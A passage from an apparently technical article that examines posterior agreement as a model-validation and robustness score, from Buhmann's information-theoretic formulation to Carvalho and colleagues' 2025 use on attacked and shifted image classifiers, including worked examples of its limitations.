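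Let σ be the standard deviation of the true weights, and γ the standard deviation of the noise divided by σ. As the problem grows, the best inverse temperature, after rescaling by √(log m / N), approaches

√(2 + γ²) / (σ(1 + γ²))

More noise therefore requires a flatter posterior. Substituting this value into the score formula gives a capacity of log m / (1 + γ²). Every solution is distinguishable without noise, and half of the bits remain when noise and signal are equally strong. In this setting, the factor 1/(1 + γ²) is the correlation between the two measurements of a weight.

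The theorem holds in a limit that real problems may not approach. For bisection, d must be much larger than log n and much smaller than n^(2/7)/√(log n). With a million points, both bounds are about 14, so no d satisfies both conditions. In simulations of ordinary bisection, which divides the whole network into halves, the formula needed a correction factor, and Buhmann and colleagues could only conjecture its general form.

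### Averages and typical data

Going from one pair of data instances to an average over all pairs is less secure than the definition suggests. Let S be the logarithm of T times the agreement for one pair. By the argument in the previous section, the receiver's error probability is at most M e^(−S), where M is the number of messages on the sender's list. Averaged over all pairs, the bound is M times the average of e^(−S). In his 2013 slides, Buhmann replaces this with M e^(−E[S]), which uses the average of S, and labels the step "typicality".

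Jensen's inequality implies that the average of e^(−S) is at least e^(−E[S]), and usually larger. Replacing the first with the second therefore lowers an upper bound, which is justified only if S is nearly always close to its average. Suppose S is 100 in 99 percent of cases and 10 in the rest, so its average is 99.1. With M = e^90 messages, the formula gives an error probability of about 0.0001. But when S is 10, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the error probability, so the true overall error probability could be about a hundred times higher.

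The main conclusion holds under a weaker condition than the formula needs. If S divided by the number of objects converges to a fixed value as that number grows, atypical data become rarer and the error probability still goes to zero at rates below that value, though not necessarily exponentially fast. The 2012 version of the argument avoided the difficulty with atypical data by bounding the error for the two given data instances, but its guarantee covers only those two.

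The 2018 paper supplies part of what is missing. Its proof for sparse bisection shows that the sum of the weights, Z, rarely falls far below a level that Buhmann and colleagues calculate. This level is close to the average of Z for flat posteriors but much lower for sharp ones, because a few unusual data instances with exceptionally good solutions dominate the average. At the peak of the score, unusual data already dominate the average of the joint sum over both instances, so averages cannot be assumed to describe typical data there. They handle this correctly by working with the average of log Z, but they prove their results for only two problems and do not return to the error bound.

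### Estimating a score that depends on unknown data

The expected score also depends on the unknown distribution of the data. For this reason, Buhmann's slides describe learning an algorithm by maximizing this score as an "open challenge". The researcher has to use an average over the available pairs instead, and can overfit it like any other empirical score. For example, an algorithm could memorize the available pairs and give the same arbitrary answer to both members of each. Its agreement would be perfect on those pairs, but it would have learned nothing about new data. Buhmann therefore required the empirical capacity of the chosen algorithm to be close to its expected capacity, but the slides do not show how to guarantee this.

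Later studies mostly worked around the difficulty. Bian and colleagues generated their own noisy networks, so they knew the distribution and could draw as many pairs as they liked. The 2018 formula needs only σ and γ, which one can estimate from two instances with many weights if the paper's assumptions hold. Fischer and colleagues had to rely on repeated splits of one data set. More splits reduce the randomness from splitting, but they add no data, and any peculiarity of the data set affects every split.

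Even when the data distribution is known, the sum over hypotheses can be too large to compute. Díaz studied this problem in sparse selection, where k of d features have a true mean of 1, the others have a mean of 0, and the task is to find the k features from noisy measurements. With d = 100 and k = 4, there are 3.9 million hypotheses. Sampling them uniformly converged too slowly, because a few hypotheses with low values of the cost function have most of the weight and a uniform sample rarely includes them. Díaz used *importance sampling*, which draws them more often and corrects for this in the average. This reduces the computation needed for the score but doesn't solve the problem of an unknown data distribution.

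In 2019, designing algorithms automatically by this criterion was still a proposal. *Provable Non-Convex Optimization and Algorithm Validation via Submodularity* describes a program that would alter the steps of a MaxCut algorithm, measure the change in information content, and keep the alterations that increase it. Such a program would need fresh pairs of networks to check the alterations it kept.

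## Posterior agreement as a measure of robustness to changed data

In the earlier versions of the theory, both data instances came from the same source and differed only by chance. In their 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Carvalho and colleagues instead use an ordinary test set as the first instance and a deliberately altered copy of it, with the same items in the same order, as the second. The classifier is already trained and stays fixed. A hypothesis now assigns one class to every item in the test set, and the score measures how far the classifier's weighting of these labellings survives the alteration.

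Computing the score doesn't require correct labels, but it does require pairing each item with an altered counterpart. This is easy if researchers create the counterparts by altering the original data. If the changed data come from another hospital with other patients, researchers have to decide which scans to pair, and pairing them by diagnosis would require labels.

Carvalho and colleagues set two requirements for a measure of robustness. It should never rise as a model reacts more strongly to a growing shift, and it should distinguish models that respond differently to the same shift. Accuracy can fail the second requirement. Suppose a two-class model gets 90 of 100 images right in the original test set and 90 right in the altered copy. If the mistakes fall on different images each time, 20 of its 100 answers have changed even though its accuracy is the same.

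### The formula

A classifier gives each class a number, called a *logit*, and chooses the class with the highest logit. If the cost of a class is minus its logit, the Gibbs posterior for one item gives class c a probability proportional to e^(β × logit of c). At β = 1 this is the *softmax*, the usual way to turn logits into probabilities.

With N items and K classes there are K^N labellings. For 10,000 images in ten classes, that number has 10,001 digits. But the cost of a labelling is a sum over items, so its probability is a product over items, and the sum over all labellings splits into N short sums. Per item, the score is

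PA = max over β ≥ 0 of (1/N) Σᵢ log( K Σ_c p(c | xᵢ′) p(c | xᵢ″) )

where xᵢ′ is the original item and xᵢ″ its altered copy. The inner sum is the overlap of the two class distributions for that item.

The score lies between 0 and log K. At β = 0 every class has probability 1/K, so the overlap is 1/K and the logarithm is log 1 = 0. Maximizing over β can only improve on that. The overlap is never more than 1, which gives the upper bound of log K, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. (The plots in the paper leave out the constants, so the values there run from −N log K to 0.)

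A single β applies to all items and to both versions of the data. If one network's logits are all ten times as large as another's, its best β is a tenth as large and the two networks get the same score. This is useful because networks often differ in overall confidence for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Two classes and a share of changed answers

Take two classes and a model that is equally confident in all its answers. The alteration flips a fraction q of them, where q is at most one half. Let a be the overlap for an image whose answer stays the same. The overlap for a flipped image is then 1 − a, and the score for a given β is

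log 2 + (1 − q) log a + q log(1 − a)

The score is highest when a = 1 − q, and its maximum is log 2 − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For q = 0.1 the maximum is 0.53 bits, and the best β gives each chosen class a probability of about 95 percent. The model with 20 changed answers out of 100 gets 0.28 bits if it is equally confident in every answer.

The result is again Shannon's capacity for a channel that flips bits, but only up to q = 1/2. A channel that flips every bit has a capacity of 1, since the receiver can flip them all back, but a classifier that reverses every answer scores 0, because no β above zero improves on a flat posterior. Zero is the right score for a measure of robustness, since such a classifier is not robust.

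The same calculation works for K classes if the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the classes it did not choose. The score is then log K − H(q) − q log(K − 1), which is 2.5 bits for ten classes with 10 percent of answers changed. A model that guesses at random, independently on the original and the copy, changes its answer with probability 1 − 1/K and scores 0.

### Attacked images

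An *adversarial attack* makes small changes to an image to make a classifier change its answer. Carvalho and colleagues attacked one undefended model and several defended ones, which their developers had trained or modified to resist such changes. They used images from CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The usual measure of robustness to these attacks is the *attack failure rate*, the share of images on which the attack fails. Posterior agreement and the attack failure rate rank the models the same way in some comparisons and differently in others.

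The attack failure rate and posterior agreement can differ because the failure rate counts flips, while the formula for posterior agreement also depends on how confident the model was in the answers that flipped. With two classes, confidence corresponds to the gap between the two logits. The table shows four models for which an attack flips 10 percent of the answers. It assumes that the attack doesn't change the size of the gap on any image.

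| Gap on flipped images, compared with the others | Attack failure rate | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 90% | 0.85 |
| Equal | 90% | 0.53 |
| Double | 90% | 0.21 |
| Five times | 90% | 0 |

A model that resists only 85 percent of attacks, but whose flipped images have one fifth of the usual gap, scores 0.78 bits. It ranks above the model in the second row, which resists 90 percent. Posterior agreement gives the better ranking if a person reviews all low-confidence answers, because a low-confidence flip then does little harm and a high-confidence one does a lot. If the system acts on every answer, the attack failure rate is more relevant.

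The score stops depending on confidence when no answer changes. β can then grow without limit, every overlap approaches 1, and the score approaches log K, even if the alteration has shrunk every gap to a tenth of its size. When answers do change, a single image can lower the score substantially. If 999 of 1,000 two-class images keep their answers and one flips with the same gap as the rest, the score is 0.99 bits. If the gap of the flipped image is a hundred times as large as the others, the score is 0.43 bits. This example is extreme, but a low score could come from a few confident flips or from many ordinary ones, so it makes sense to look at the overlaps of individual images too.

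The score isn't always concave in β, although Carvalho and colleagues describe it that way. A concave curve always bends downwards, so any peak is its highest point. In the two-class case with equal gaps, the score near β = 0 grows in proportion to (1 − 2q)β², which bends upwards whenever q is below one half, though the full curve still has only one peak. In the last example, with one very confident flip among 1,000 images, the score first falls below zero as β increases, then climbs to 0.43 bits. A search that starts at β = 0 and only goes uphill would stay there and report a score of 0. Trying a wide range of values for β avoids this problem and takes little extra computation, because the logits need computing only once.

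### Shifted digits and the choice of a model

The second set of experiments used images of digits whose appearance the researchers changed in one or more respects, called shift factors. They compared ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) with two other ways of training a classifier. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) divides the training data into environments, such as different sources of images, and looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment. LISA blends pairs of training images that have the same label but come from different environments, or that come from the same environment but have different labels, to make the model rely less on signs of where an image came from. IRM and LISA are meant for shifted data, so a good measure of robustness should show whether they help.

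Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that with five shift factors the score can rise slightly while accuracy falls. This is hard to reconcile with their first requirement, at least if one judges a model's reaction to the shift by its mistakes. The calculation for attacked images shows one way this could happen, since a model that flips 15 percent of its answers with low confidence scores higher than one that flips 10 percent with full confidence. The score can also rise when a model repeats a mistake. If a model is wrong about an image, right about a mildly altered copy, and wrong in the original way about a strongly altered one, its accuracy is lower on the strongly altered copy than on the mildly altered one, but its agreement is higher.

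Carvalho and colleagues also used posterior agreement to decide which trained model to keep. Researchers usually make this choice by comparing accuracy on held-out data. The gains reached 16.6 percentage points, and the largest loss was 2.8 points. This is the most practical evidence for the score, because it tests whether stability on one pair of data sets helps find a model that does well elsewhere.

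With ERM, however, there was no gain when a misleading cue was perfectly tied to the label. Suppose every 7 in the training images is red and no other digit is. Both colour and shape then identify the 7s in those images, so ERM does not favour shape. If all the candidate models rely on colour, no selection rule can find a better one among them. The score also depends on how the copy is altered. If the 7s are still red in the copy, a model that uses only colour will give the same answers on both versions and get a high score.

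### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that puts every image in the same class is unaffected by any change in its input, so it gets the highest possible posterior agreement, log K. Carvalho and colleagues show this by comparing constant, perfect and random classifiers. They accept the result, arguing that posterior agreement measures robustness, which is separate from accuracy.

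This is a fair description of "robustness", but in the original theory a high score meant that an answer was both stable and informative, whereas a high 2025 score means only that it is stable. The scores differ because they use different numbers of possible messages. Buhmann's 2010 formula counts only the distinct groupings that renaming can produce, so a single group scores 0. The 2025 formula multiplies each overlap by K, which amounts to counting all K^N labellings as possible messages or, in Bayesian terms, assuming a uniform prior over labellings.

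The effect is easy to calculate for ten images and two classes. In each row of the table, the classifier gives the same answers on both versions of the images, so the agreement is 1.

| Images in each class | Distinct renamings | Score with the 2010 count | Score with the 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 10 bits |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 8.0 bits | 10 bits |

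The two counts converge as the test set grows if the classes are balanced, because the number of renamings, measured in bits, approaches 1 bit per image. They stay far apart when most images get the same answer.

The problem also affects classifiers that are nearly constant. A medical classifier might react only to meaningless pixel noise and label 95 percent of scans benign and 5 percent malignant. On a copy of the scans with new noise, its labels are statistically independent of the first ones, so they differ on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent of the scans. If it is equally confident throughout, the formula gives it 0.55 bits. That is slightly more than the 0.53 bits of a balanced classifier that keeps 90 percent of its labels, although the mutual information between the noise-driven classifier's two sets of labels is zero.

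One can repair this without labels. The 2010 theory would replace the term log 2 with the entropy of the class sizes, which is 0.29 bits for a 95 to 5 split. The score of the noise-driven classifier then falls to −0.17 bits, so the error bound gives no guarantee, while the balanced classifier stays at 0.53 bits. But the correction also lowers the maximum score when the classes really are unequal. If 95 percent of patients are healthy, even a perfect classifier could score no more than 0.29 bits. That seems acceptable for comparing models on the same scans, but it makes scores from different data sets harder to compare.

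Without such a correction, nobody should choose a classifier by posterior agreement alone. This is a particular risk in model selection, because a barely trained network may give nearly the same answer to every input. A sensible procedure would first use labelled data to discard models below some minimum accuracy, then compare the scores of the rest, which can still be computed without labels.

Carvalho and colleagues list the uniform prior and the restriction to a finite set of hypotheses as limitations of their method. A finite set suits classification but excludes models that predict a quantity such as a temperature or a price. Frank and Buhmann had encountered the same problem in their SVD experiments.

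### Evidence from another consistency score

In an independent study from October 2026, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh tested a related idea on single predictions. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a small rotation, blur and added noise. They recorded how often the classifier kept its answer and how much its confidence moved, and combined the two into a consistency score. This score differs from posterior agreement and rates individual images rather than whole models, but both are based on the assumption that how answers change when the data is altered provides information that the original answers do not.

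On unaltered data, that assumption mostly failed. Across 201 evaluations, the consistency score was worse at detecting mistakes than the model's highest softmax probability in every family of models. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. An alteration can change the answer only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the distance that the alteration moves the logits. The original output already shows the gap, so consistency can add information only through the distance. Among images with the same gap, ranking them by distance put a mistake above a correct answer only about 51.5 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

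Consistency helped when the model's confidence had itself been corrupted. Under a standard attack, it ranked clean and attacked images correctly 83 percent of the time. The softmax probability did so only 37 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the attack made the model more confident. Consistency also outperformed the logit gap on noisy photographs. Carvalho and colleagues propose posterior agreement for these conditions, so the results give their approach some indirect support. However, the gain under noise did not extend to kinds of shift absent from training, and an attacker who also aimed for stable answers could evade detection, though far fewer of those attacks succeeded.

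The study also found that the gap between stability and correctness can be large in practice. On a collection of retinal scans, many wrong answers were stable, even when Kalita and Singh trained the whole network on such scans. This was partly because class frequencies differed between the training and test data. Correcting for this difference closed about 40 percent of the gap between accuracy and consistency. Misclassifying a diseased retina as healthy on both versions of a scan would not lower a model's posterior agreement either.
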